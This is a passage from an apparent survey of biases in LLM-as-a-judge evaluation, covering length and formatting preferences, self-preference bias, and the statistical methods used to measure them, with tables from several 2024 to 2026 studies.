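Soumik (2026) combined padding with cutting in *Judging the Judges*, which shares its title with the paper by Shi and colleagues. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 50 questions, then expanded its answers from an average of 64 words to 178 without adding new facts. Five judges compared the two versions and could declare a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs on which it chose the longer version minus the share on which it chose the shorter one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and a judge that always declares a tie scores zero.

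For the other half of the test, Soumik took 25 comprehensive answers averaging 485 words and cut each one off at the end of a sentence, leaving about 40% of its length.

| Judge | Preference for the longer version, simple prompt | Preference for the longer version, step-by-step prompt | Chose the complete answer over the truncated one, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | 88% |
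| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | 100% |

The two tests together are most informative for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. With the simple prompt, neither favored the longer version of the expanded pairs, yet both almost always chose the complete answer over the truncated one, so they were not just rewarding brevity. For Llama and the two Gemini models, the truncation test adds little, because a preference for length would also lead them to choose the complete answer.

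With 50 pairs and no ties, each score has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.27 (ties would narrow it). Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly favored the longer version, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's +0.24 and Claude's −0.12 could both be chance. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the "expanded" version came out shorter than the original. Soumik kept these pairs and counted the original as the longer answer, so in almost a third of the test, choosing the longer answer meant choosing the one without padding.

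The wording of the prompt can also change a judge's length preference, much as it can change which position the judge favors. When Soumik asked for a step-by-step analysis before the verdict, GPT-4o's length preference went from neutral to +0.26, and Claude's preference for the shorter version disappeared.

Formatting also complicates the question, because long chatbot answers often come with headings and lists. Soumik had the same judges compare answers in Markdown, the code chatbots use for such formatting, with the same content in plain prose. On the same scale from −1 to 1, four of the five judges favored Markdown by 0.40 to 0.76, and GPT-4o by 0.10. Two human annotators chose the Markdown version only 57% of the time. The judges' preferences for Markdown are larger than their preferences for length, so part of what looks like a preference for length in ordinary answers may be a preference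 for formatting.

### Comparing judges with people

Comparing judges with people is another way to separate length from quality. If a judge picks the longer answer more often than people do on the same pairs, the difference is hard to attribute to better content. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, found that GPT-4o-mini exceeded the human preference for longer answers by 11.3 points and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9, while the small models Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favored longer answers slightly less than people did. The average excess across all judges was 4.7 points.

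The pairs that people called a tie give a cleaner test. If the answers are equally good, a judge with no preference for length that still names a winner should pick the longer one about half the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges picked it 68.7% of the time. People may call a tie when one answer is slightly better, so a little of the excess could be because the longer answer was better.

### Correlations below 0.011 in 21 judges

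Norman and colleagues, by contrast, concluded that verbosity bias had fallen substantially over two generations of models. Their 2026 comparison of 21 judges, described in the previous section, also measured the correlation between the difference in length of two MT-Bench answers and the judge's verdict. The highest value was 0.0103, for GPT-4o-mini, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means that the verdict follows length perfectly. They recommended that people who validate judges stop giving verbosity bias priority when they use standard pairwise prompts. They also cautioned that they had used a single prompt and a single measure, and did not claim that the bias was gone.

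Zarei and colleagues reported the opposite in November 2026. They first had their four judges compare the news summaries before any revision for length. The longer summary won about 74% of decided pairs, and the correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25, roughly 24 times the highest value in the other study.

The 74% is not a pure measure of bias, because the longer summaries may also have been better. When words are limited, a longer summary has room for another fact, and the judges had the article, so they could see what each summary left out. Length also depended on which model wrote the summary. The prompt asked for a tenth of the article's length, and 60% of GPT-OSS-120B's first drafts came within 10% of that target, compared with 7% of GLM-4.5-Air's. If the models that wrote the most were also the best at summarizing, length would have predicted the winner even if it had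 no influence on the judges.

Zarei and colleagues then had the model revise each summary until it met a target length. After each draft, a program counted the words and sent the model the count, the target and the difference. Only 4 of the 800 summaries still missed the target after 100 attempts. The longer summary now won about 57% of decided pairs (54.7% to 59.1% for individual judges), and the correlation fell to about 0.16. The number of revisions was almost unrelated to the judges' preferences, so the revising itself probably did not cause the drop.

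The remaining preference for longer summaries is still well above zero. After the revision, winning summaries were on average only about one word longer than losing ones, down from 13 or 14. This average understates how much the lengths differed, because pairs won by the shorter summary count as negative. If the gaps were equally large whichever summary won, the typical difference was about 28 words before the revision and 7 after it. Seven words are enough to include another fact, so the remaining preference could reflect content, as Zarei and colleagues suggest, or a weaker form of the same bias.

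### Is a correlation near zero plausible?

The low correlations on MT-Bench are surprising because people tend to prefer longer answers too. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a large multilingual comparison of human and model judges, the models chose the longer answer in about 60% of comparisons where it was 40 to 100 words longer, and people favored length slightly more.

Suppose the human voters on MT-Bench also chose the longer answer in 60% of decided pairs. The judges in Norman and colleagues' study agreed with the voters about 83% of the time when ties are left out. If the disagreements had nothing to do with length, such a judge would choose the longer answer in

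$$0.60 \times 0.83 + 0.40 \times 0.17 \approx 57\%$$

of pairs. In the summary study, a share of 57% went with a correlation of 0.16. The relation between the two numbers depends on the data, but a correlation of around 0.1 would be unremarkable here, and 0.01 would be strange. Either the MT-Bench voters hardly cared about length, or all 21 judges leaned toward short answers by just enough to cancel the voters' preference, or something is wrong with the measurement.

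The values are also smaller than would normally occur by chance. With 2,391 pairs, a judge whose verdicts had no relation to length would still show a correlation of about 0.02, positive or negative, since chance correlations have a standard deviation of roughly $1/\sqrt{2391}$. All 21 values are below that, and 18 lie between 0.0004 and 0.0046. The judges saw the same answers and often agreed, so their correlations should be similar, but not this similar. If two judges disagreed on only 10% of pairs, their correlations would typically differ by about 0.013.

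One possible explanation is that the analysis didn't swap the lengths when the answers swapped positions. Suppose answer X has 300 words, answer Y has 200, and the judge prefers X in both orders. Its verdict is "A" when X comes first and "B" when X comes second. If the analysis swaps the lengths along with the answers, both verdicts count as choices of the longer answer. If it records A as 100 words longer both times, the second verdict counts as a choice of the shorter answer, and the two verdicts cancel out, so the preference doesn't appear in the result.

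Only the pairs on which a judge flipped its verdict would then affect the correlation. With flip rates of about 10%, chance correlations would shrink to around $0.02 \times \sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.006, which fits the published values well. This doesn't prove that such an error occurred, but it is an easy one to make. Soumik's first analysis also confused slots with lengths, and the paper still contains the claim that all five judges preferred the shorter version, which its corrected results contradict. Norman and colleagues plan to release every verdict with the order of the answers, which would let others recompute the correlations.

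The padding study and the human-preference study also disagree with the near-zero result for the same models. Llama 3.3 70B has a correlation of 0.0011 on MT-Bench, but it had the strongest preference for the longer version in Soumik's test and exceeded the human preference by 9.9 points in *PRIMEAPE*.

Even a correctly calculated correlation can miss a bias. If the shorter answers in a test set happen to be better, a judge's preference for length and its preference for quality may cancel out. The same can happen if a judge prefers long essays but short solutions to math problems. A linear correlation also assumes that each additional word has the same effect. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese reward models, both human annotators and GPT-4o tended to favor the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate, but the humans favored the shorter one when the difference was very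 large. Pairs with very large differences weigh heavily in a correlation, so they can hide a preference in most of the others. Dubois and colleagues' equation is less affected by this because the tanh function limits the influence of extreme lengths.

For these reasons, the correlations are weak evidence that verbosity bias has disappeared. Soumik's padding test and the ties in *PRIMEAPE* measure the bias more directly, and both suggest that it persists in several widely used models.

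### When a change of length reverses the verdict

*Auditing the Judge*, a November 2026 preprint from Microsoft and Yonsei University, measures how much length influences individual verdicts. The researchers first examine cases in which models and people disagreed, looking for features that might explain why. They then take cases in which the judge and the people agreed, edit the answers to change one feature, and count how often the judge switches to the other answer.

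According to EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (2026), changing the length of the answers reversed GPT-4o's verdict in 36.6% of tests. Rewriting answers as comprehensive lists reversed 39.4% of its verdicts, the largest effect of five presentation features. Averaged across the judges, the list format reversed 28.6% of verdicts, a professional tone 15.4% and technical jargon 8.3%.

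This can be consistent with Soumik's finding that GPT-4o was almost neutral about length, because the two measures differ. Soumik's score subtracts choices of the shorter answer from choices of the longer one, while a reversal rate counts changes in either direction. A judge could reverse many verdicts and still have a score near zero, just as it can have a high flip rate and a low aggregate bias when answers swap places.

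The 36.6% therefore does not mean that GPT-4o chose the longer answer in all those cases. It includes any verdicts that would have changed if the researchers had simply repeated the prompt. Lukassen and colleagues use the excess over repetition, which would be lower. Some reversals may also be justified, because shortening an answer can remove something important and lengthening one can introduce a mistake. People agreed with the judge about the original answers, but they might also have changed their minds after the edits.

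### Where a preference for length may come from

Human preferences are one likely source of judges' length bias. Dubois and colleagues found the same bias in people's choices in the data behind AlpacaEval, and human annotators in *PARIKSHA* favored longer answers slightly more than the model judges did. When the Hindi annotators in *PRIMEAPE* judged relevance, they chose the longer answer 85.6% of the time.

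Developers train reward models on people's choices between answers. If people usually chose the longer answer, a reward model can predict their choices fairly well from length alone, without learning what made the answers good. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger et al., 2026) cites research from 2023 that found reward models gave longer answers higher scores even when the extra text didn't help. A chatbot trained with such a reward model might then prefer longer answers when it acts as a judge, but this is harder to show because it would require testing the same model as a judge before and after the training.

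Newer reward models don't all have the bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. The researchers had a model rewrite solutions to be at least two or three times as long while keeping the same final answer. They could then compare how often a reward model preferred the correct solution when it was the short one and when it was the long one:

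| Reward model | Accuracy when the correct solution is short | Accuracy when the correct solution is long |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The model based on DeBERTa, an older language model, did much better when the correct solution was long. The other four did better when it was short, so on these problems they were biased against length. This may be specific to math, where padding doesn't improve a solution, but it shows that training on preferences doesn't always make a model favor long answers.

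Longer answers may win mainly because they contain more information, which would often be a good reason to prefer them. As Borisov and colleagues summarize it, *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits a model's win rate into desirability, which does not depend on length, and "information mass", which does. But the same study found that Llama 3 8B also gave a much higher win rate to answers lengthened by copying and pasting text, which adds no new information. The larger Llama 3 70B, like GPT-4, showed this effect less strongly.

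Judges may also prefer longer answers because they treat length as a sign of effort. Jain (2026) suggests this in the blog post *Why You Shouldn't Always Trust LLMs as Judges*, reasoning that models learn from human writing, in which longer answers signal effort. The post gives no experimental evidence for this. If the idea is right, length should matter most when a judge cannot assess the content.

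Some evidence suggests that judges prefer longer answers because of their length. Borisov and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Chiang and Lee in which the questions contained the answers and needed no calculation. GPT-4, acting as a judge, systematically preferred long solutions, even when the long one was wrong and a short one was right. Length would be an especially misleading cue in that case, because models tend to be wordier when they are less certain and their wordy answers are often less accurate, according to other research that Borisov and colleagues cite.

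The results by language in *PRIMEAPE* fit less well with the idea that judges fall back on length when they can't assess the content. Models have seen far less Yoruba text than Spanish, so if the idea were right, judges should have favored the longer answer more often in Yoruba. But when annotators called a tie and the judge did not, judges picked the longer answer in 79.4% of Spanish cases and only 53.6% of Yoruba cases.

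## How can a judge's bias toward its own answers be measured?

A judge may usually pick its own answers because they are better, so researchers need an independent standard for how often those answers should win. They have used answer keys, human scores and the verdicts of other models. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) added a stricter test that also measures how often a judge picks another model's wrong answers. With this test, about 90% of the self-preference found by earlier methods disappeared on average.

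### Why a judge's win rate for itself is misleading

Suppose a strong model gives the better answer to 90 of 100 questions and, as a judge, picks its own answer 90 times. A weak model gives the better answer to 10 of the questions but picks its own answer 30 times. Only the weak model is biased, although it picks its own answer a third as often as the strong model does.

Real judges show the same pattern. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges and found that models that answered more questions correctly also preferred their own answers more often. The correlations were 0.80 for math, 0.82 for factual questions and 0.77 for coding.

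Very large self-preference figures are hard to interpret without an independent measure of answer quality. *Structural Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Piaget, Rosselet and Gaspoz, 2026) reports a self-preference of up to 73.3 percentage points. Four language models wrote definitions of words, then judged 8,000 comparisons involving these definitions and those of five established English dictionaries. The comparisons were blind, so authors' names could not influence the judges. But the abstract mentions no independent verdict on which definitions were better, and it does not give the baseline for the 73.3 points. If the model with that score wrote the best definitions, part of its lead reflects quality rather than bias.

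All four models judged the definitions, so the study's data could help settle this. If the other three also favored that model's definitions, quality would be the more likely explanation.

### Tasks with checkable answers

If questions have known correct answers, researchers can check whether a judge is right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues used math problems, programming tasks and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven models, in both orders, and the researchers counted contradictory verdicts as ties. They then separated deserved from harmful self-preference by looking at pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

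The "legitimate self-preference ratio" is the share of a judge's votes for its own answers that go to correct answers. The "harmful self-preference propensity" is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right.

In math, about 97% of Qwen2.5-72B's votes for its own answers were correct, but it also picked its own answer in 86% of the pairs where the other answer was the correct one (its harmful rate). Both rates can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge's own answer is the correct one in 95 of 100 pairs, and it picks itself in all 95 and in four of the other five. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, or 96%, but its harmful rate is four out of five, or 80%.

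A high harmful rate doesn't prove favoritism either, because the judge may overlook mistakes in every model's answers. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, have judges decide whether an answer meets individual criteria that a program can also check, such as passing a particular software test. To account for general leniency, they take the share of failed criteria that a judge wrongly marks as passed in its own answers and divide it by the same share for models from other families. A judge that is equally lenient with both gets a ratio of 1.

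GPT-5's ratio was about 20 on programming tasks. On instructions such as "no commas" it was 1.47, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53, which is compatible with no bias.

A ratio of 20 can easily arise when a judge makes few mistakes, for example if it wrongly passes 10% of its own failures and 0.5% of other models' failures. GPT-5's verdicts matched the software tests 97% of the time, so its error rate for other models was probably low. Problem difficulty may also raise the ratio, because a model that is good at programming fails mostly on hard problems, where errors are difficult to spot, while weaker models also fail on easy ones. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the formula for the ratio does not include that control.

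### Other judges as the standard

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, use the majority verdict of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 as the reference label. None of these three models wrote the answers being compared. A judge's "DBG score" is the win rate it gives its own answers minus their win rate under the reference labels.

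When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B, it picked its own 52.3% of the time. The three uninvolved models picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so its DBG score was −2.2 points. If anything, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, even though it picked them more than half the time.

The score can be written with the log-odds used earlier for position bias. Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the judge's own answer is really better, and $b$ the extra credit it gives itself. Then

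$$\text{DBG} = \text{average of}\ \big[\text{logistic}(\delta + b) - \text{logistic}(\delta)\big].$$

As with position bias, the effect is largest on close pairs. A bias of $b = 1$ adds 23 points when the answers are equally good, but only about 3 when $\delta = 3$. DBG scores from different sets of pairs are therefore hard to compare. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using only pairs of equal quality.

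The labels are a weak point. Chen, Wang and colleagues compared them with human verdicts on 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. People preferred the larger model 63% of the time, and it won 66% of the time according to the labels. But the labels matched the human verdicts on only 74% of individual pairs (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.43), and the overall win rates were close because errors in opposite directions largely canceled out. The labels may therefore be accurate enough to estimate an average win rate but wrong about many of the pairs on which a judge seems to favor itself.

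Another method uses the other models' rankings as a baseline. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing US physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote each one. The researchers compared the rank an answer received from the model that wrote it with its average rank from the other seven. Because both ranks are for the same answer, its quality cannot explain the difference.

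On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The table shows how misleading the plain win rate would have been. Its percentages are the share of comparisons in which a model's answer ranked above a competitor's. The percentages for the other seven judges follow from the published ranks, since moving up one place in a list of eight means winning another seventh of the comparisons, or about 14 percentage points.

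| Model | Win rate according to itself | Win rate according to the other seven | Places gained by judging itself | Score it gave itself minus the others' average (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 30% | 20% | 0.73 | +0.64 |
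| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57% | 47% | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 60% | 51% | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% | 0.32 | 0.00 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above almost every competitor's, but the other judges ranked them nearly as high. GPT-5.6 Sol picked itself less often but had a far larger bias. Both Qwen models usually ranked their own answers near the bottom, yet still higher than the other judges did.

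The last column shows why raw scores are a poor basis for this comparison. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did, but ranked them more than two places higher. This could happen if it scored all answers strictly, but its competitors' answers more strictly than its own.

Some of the 1.22-place gap comes from the other judges' biases, because each of them also ranks its own answer higher and so pushes the rest down. If all eight judges were equally biased, this would account for an eighth of the gap. The other seven may also be wrong about the medicine, in which case a model that correctly credits its own answer with a strength they missed would look biased. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers when the study appeared, so nobody can yet tell how often that happened.

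A measure of this bias must compare how different judges treat the same answer, rather than how one judge treats different answers. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show why in *Who Judges Matters*, which examines bias toward answers from a judge's own model family. They first subtracted the support a judge gave other families from the support it gave its own. On this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, did not (−0.004). But these scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of each family's answers. When the researchers instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, Qwen and Yi had the same bias, 0.076.

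### Regression with human scores

Human scores can replace the outside judges, but people and models use rating scales differently, so subtracting one score from the other may only show that a judge is lenient. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, deal with this by fitting a regression:

$$\text{judge's score} = \alpha + \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_F\,[\text{same family}] + \eta_d + \varepsilon$$

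$S$ is the average human score for the answer. $\alpha$ and $\delta_j$ set the general level of judge $j$'s scores, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely they follow the human scores. Each bracket equals 1 when the description inside it applies and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma_j$ is the extra credit the judge gives its own answers and $\lambda_F$ is the extra credit it gives other models from its family. $\eta_d$ accounts for differences between the rating criteria, and $\varepsilon$ for random variation.

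In one of their illustrations, $\beta_j$ is 0.8, $\gamma_j$ is 0.25, and the other terms are zero. If people score two answers 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.40 to the one from another model and 0.65 to its own.

Nine models answered 596 prompts, and three trained annotators rated every answer on criteria such as completeness and factual correctness. The same nine models then judged the answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings justified. Llama 3 8B scored its own answers too low, mainly because it underrated their faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, but so were the differences between models, because most average scores lay between 0.90 and the maximum of 1. A bias of about 0.02 was about as large as the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

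The method relies on the human scores to measure quality. If they are noisy, the regression underestimates $\beta_j$ and leaves some real quality unexplained, so a model whose answers are better can appear to favor itself. All three annotators gave the same score 81% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.28, which can happen when most scores are high. As a check, Spiliopoulou and colleagues replaced the human scores with those of models from an uninvolved family and got similar results.

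The regression also assumes that people and judges share any other preferences, such as one for longer answers. If only the judge favors longer answers and its own are short, the regression could miss a real self-preference. Adding a term for length hardly changed the estimates in these data.

*Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro, November 2026) applied a version of this regression to six newer judges. Three of them were diffusion models, which refine a whole block of text at once instead of writing one token after another. Each model answered 150 prompts and scored all the answers from 1 to 10. The regression used the average score from the other five judges in place of human scores, and it replaced the family term with a term for models that generate text in the same way.

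Five of the six judges gave their own answers extra points, and the effect was statistically significant for four. The effect was 0.38 points across all six judges, ranging from close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.82 for Gemma-4-26B-A4B. However, because this method uses a panel of other models as the standard, it again counts a judge's well-founded disagreement with the panel as bias.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a similar regression in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* and found no self-preference on average. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a common list of 200, then rated all the sets on a seven-point scale without knowing who had chosen them. The models wrote no text, so style could not reveal the author. Kimi K2.6 rated its own sets 1.09 points higher than the others, but nearly all the judges rated Kimi's sets highly.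 GPT-5.5 rated its own sets 0.86 points higher.

A self-preference of 0.18 points remained after controlling for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. Excluding two judges that gave almost everything one of two adjacent scores reduced it to 0.003. Such judges can distort the result because they score good and bad work almost alike, so they appear to favor themselves if their own work is poor.

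These results don't rule out self-preference in ordinary judging, where style may matter a great deal. Individual judges can also be biased even when the average effect is zero, and Chae and colleagues found that the effect varied considerably between judges.

### Undeserved wins and missed wins

A single figure for bias combines different mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues separate them with this equation:

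$$\text{Bias} = (1 - \text{Acc})\cdot\text{ILSP} - \text{Acc}\cdot(1 - \text{LSP})$$

- **Acc** is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer really is better.
- **ILSP** (illegitimate self-preference) is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse.
- **LSP** (legitimate self-preference) is the average probability that it votes for its own answer when that answer is better.

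The first product is the share of undeserved wins that the judge gives itself, and the second is the share of deserved wins that it fails to give itself. With Acc = 0.8, ILSP = 0.5 and LSP = 0.95,

$$\text{Bias} = 0.2 \times 0.5 - 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.10 - 0.04 = 0.06.$$

In 100 pairs, the judge gives itself 10 undeserved wins and misses 4 deserved ones, so it gets 86 wins instead of 80. If LSP were 0.875, it would miss 10 deserved wins and the bias would be zero, even though it would still vote for half of its own bad answers. Roytburg and colleagues therefore focus on ILSP, which is closely related to the harmful rate of Chen, Wei and colleagues.

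If a judge picks winners at random, both probabilities in the equation are 0.5, and the bias is 0.5 − Acc. The judge then appears to favor its own answers by 40 points if they should win 10% of the time, and to be biased against them by 40 points if they should win 90% of the time.

Random choice may explain the largest DBG scores. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured 41.7 points for the tiny Qwen2.5-0.5B when it compared its answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B. A judge choosing at random would pick its own answers half the time, which would produce that score if those answers deserved to win about 8% of the time.

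ILSP has the same problem, because it covers exactly the questions the judge answered badly. A judge that could not solve a problem may also be unable to tell a right solution from a wrong one. If so, it will vote for its own wrong answer about half the time, and would do the same if another model had written that answer.

### Another model's wrong answer as a control

Roytburg and colleagues test for this bias by changing which model wrote the wrong answer. They start with a question that the judge got wrong and another model got right, and measure the probability that the judge votes for its own answer. Then they replace the judge's answer with a third model's wrong answer to the same question, keep the correct answer, and measure the probability that the judge votes for the new wrong answer. The two probabilities should be similar if the judge is only confused by the question, but the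 first should be higher if it favors its own work. When several other models also got the question wrong, the researchers average over them.

For questions without an answer key, they used answers that were worse according to a reference label. They applied the control to reproductions of four earlier studies, with 37,448 comparisons in all, and presented every pair in both orders. The results vary, as this selection shows. The figures for other models' answers are calculated from the published differences.

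| Judge | Task | Vote for its own wrong or worse answer | Vote for another model's wrong or worse answer | Difference in points | Wrong or worse answers by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MMLU | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Math | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
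| Llama 3.3 70B | Math | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 | 1,476 |
| GPT-4 | CNN/Daily Mail news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4 | XSum news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

The tiny Qwen model chose its own worse answers half the time and chose other models' worse answers just as often, so its large DBG score came from guessing, not self-preference. Llama 3.1 8B also had almost no preference for its own mistakes on MMLU.

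The large models were different. Llama 3.3 70B voted for its own wrong answers on MMLU with a probability of 65.4%, and 23.3 percentage points of that remained after the control. The remaining bias is substantial, though much smaller than the original figure. The same model showed no self-preference in math, so a judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

In math, Roytburg and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 54% of the time, compared with 86% in the original study by Chen, Wei and colleagues. The original study counts a vote in one order and a tie in the other as a full vote, while Roytburg and colleagues average probabilities over both orders. Neither figure is precise, because Qwen2.5-72B made very few mistakes in math.

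### What the 90% figure means

Roytburg and colleagues report that the judges' difficulty with the questions accounts for an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference, leaving 10.4% above the control. The 89.6% is an unweighted average of the relative reductions in 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries, so a judge with 20 wrong answers counts as much as one with 2,000.

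It also counts reversals as reductions of more than 100%. For example, Llama 3.2 3B's figure on MMLU went from 18.7 to −12.6 points, which counted as a reduction of 167% and offset biases that remained in other judges. If every reversal counted as exactly 100%, the average reduction would be about 85%. The original method would give about 93% if the news summaries were included.

An average like this can also hide how common the remaining bias is. Judges still preferred their own mistakes by a statistically significant amount in 28 of the 54 combinations, including the news summaries, although the bias was smaller than earlier studies had suggested.

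### How good is the control?

The control works only if the other model's answer is as bad as the judge's. With an answer key, both answers are wrong, but one may be more convincing. With labels from other models, both are worse than the same third answer, but one may be much worse than the other.

This makes GPT-4's reversal on news summaries hard to interpret. GPT-4 voted for its own worse summaries less often than for those of other models, which could reflect either a bias against itself or the quality of the other summaries. Those came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes-3-405B, all newer than GPT-4, and if they were better than GPT-4's, a fair judge would also have voted for them more often. The result still shows that GPT-4's original figure of nearly 50% is weak evidence of self-preference.

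A judge may also prefer its own wrong answer because it would choose that answer whoever wrote it. For example, a model that answers a question with C will tend to choose C again as a judge, which looks like self-preference when the control answer is B. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only control answers that made the same mistake as the judge. In a separate check, they used only the two models whose overall accuracy was closest to the judge's.

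They conclude that their results hold up under both checks, but the estimates for some judges changed considerably. Averaged over math, coding and MMLU, Llama 3.3 70B's preference for its own mistakes was 4.4 points with all available control answers, 13.5 points with control answers that made the same mistake, and 2.1 points with control answers from the two most similar models. The last figure has a standard error of 3.2 points, so it is compatible with zero. The three estimates for Qwen2.5-72B were 12.8, 7.9 and 7.9 points, so its bias is better established.

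The reference labels are another source of error. GPT-5 labeled the news summaries, and the three models used by Chen, Wang and colleagues labeled the AlpacaEval, translation and truthfulness answers. Those three models agreed only moderately, with kappas between 0.60 and 0.68. If a label wrongly marks a judge's answer as worse, the judge's correct vote for that answer counts as illegitimate. The math, coding and multiple-choice results don't depend on labels from models.

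Most of the judges are also old by the standards of late 2026. They include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and several versions of Llama 3, and the newest is Llama 4 Scout. The low average may not apply to current models, especially because the remaining bias was often largest in the strongest judges tested.

The medical study by Ansari and colleagues lacks this control, but guessing can't explain its main results. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average. The other judges ranked GPT-5.6 Terra's answers about 3.7 on average, so guessing would have made Terra rank its own answers lower than they did, but it ranked them at about 1.4. The same argument applies to Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, and GPT-5.6 Sol's gain of almost three places is also far too large for chance. Random errors could account for the whole effect only for the two Qwen models,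 whose answers the other judges ranked near the bottom. The stronger models may still have preferred their answers because they agreed with the medical advice in them, and a comparison with other judges cannot distinguish that from a preference for their own writing.

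## Why do judges favor their own answers?

A judge might favor its own answer because it recognizes its own writing, because it prefers text similar to what it would have written, because it makes the same mistake when judging as it did when answering, or because the prompt labels the answer as its own. Only the first three could explain a preference in most of the studies described so far, since the judges in those studies saw anonymous answers.

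The explanations are hard to separate because a judge's own answer is usually at once familiar to the judge, possibly recognizable as its own, and consistent with what it treats as the correct answer.

### Self-recognition

If judges favor their own answers because they recognize them, a judge that can't recognize its own text shouldn't favor it, and a judge that gets better at recognizing it should become more biased. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng tested this with GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024).

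Each model summarized 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, which also contain summaries written by people. The researchers then showed each model its own summary alongside one from another source. One prompt asked which summary was better, and another asked which one the model had written. The self-preference and self-recognition scores are the average probability the model gave its own summary across both orders of the pair.

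Without special training, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from those written by people. It also reversed its preference on 89% of pairs when the two summaries switched order, so its self-preference score depends on small differences in confidence. Recognition was much worse when the models saw one summary at a time, and GPT-4 almost always answered that it had not written the summary, even when it had.

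The researchers next fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on a small set of examples. Training the models to identify their own summaries, using pairs of summaries from 500 articles, raised recognition accuracy above 90%. The researchers trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, to answer "1" every time, or to answer at random. Training raised recognition in some copies and lowered it in others, and self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with recognition.

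Better writing would have justified the stronger preference that came with better recognition, but it does not explain the result. Panickssery and colleagues compared summaries by the fine-tuned copies with those by the original models. The average preference for the fine-tuned copies' summaries was 0.46, where 0.5 means no preference.

But this linear relationship doesn't require self-recognition. Suppose a model can't tell which summary it wrote, and answers both questions by choosing the one it finds better. Its self-recognition and self-preference scores will then be equal, and any training that changes which summaries it prefers will change both scores together.

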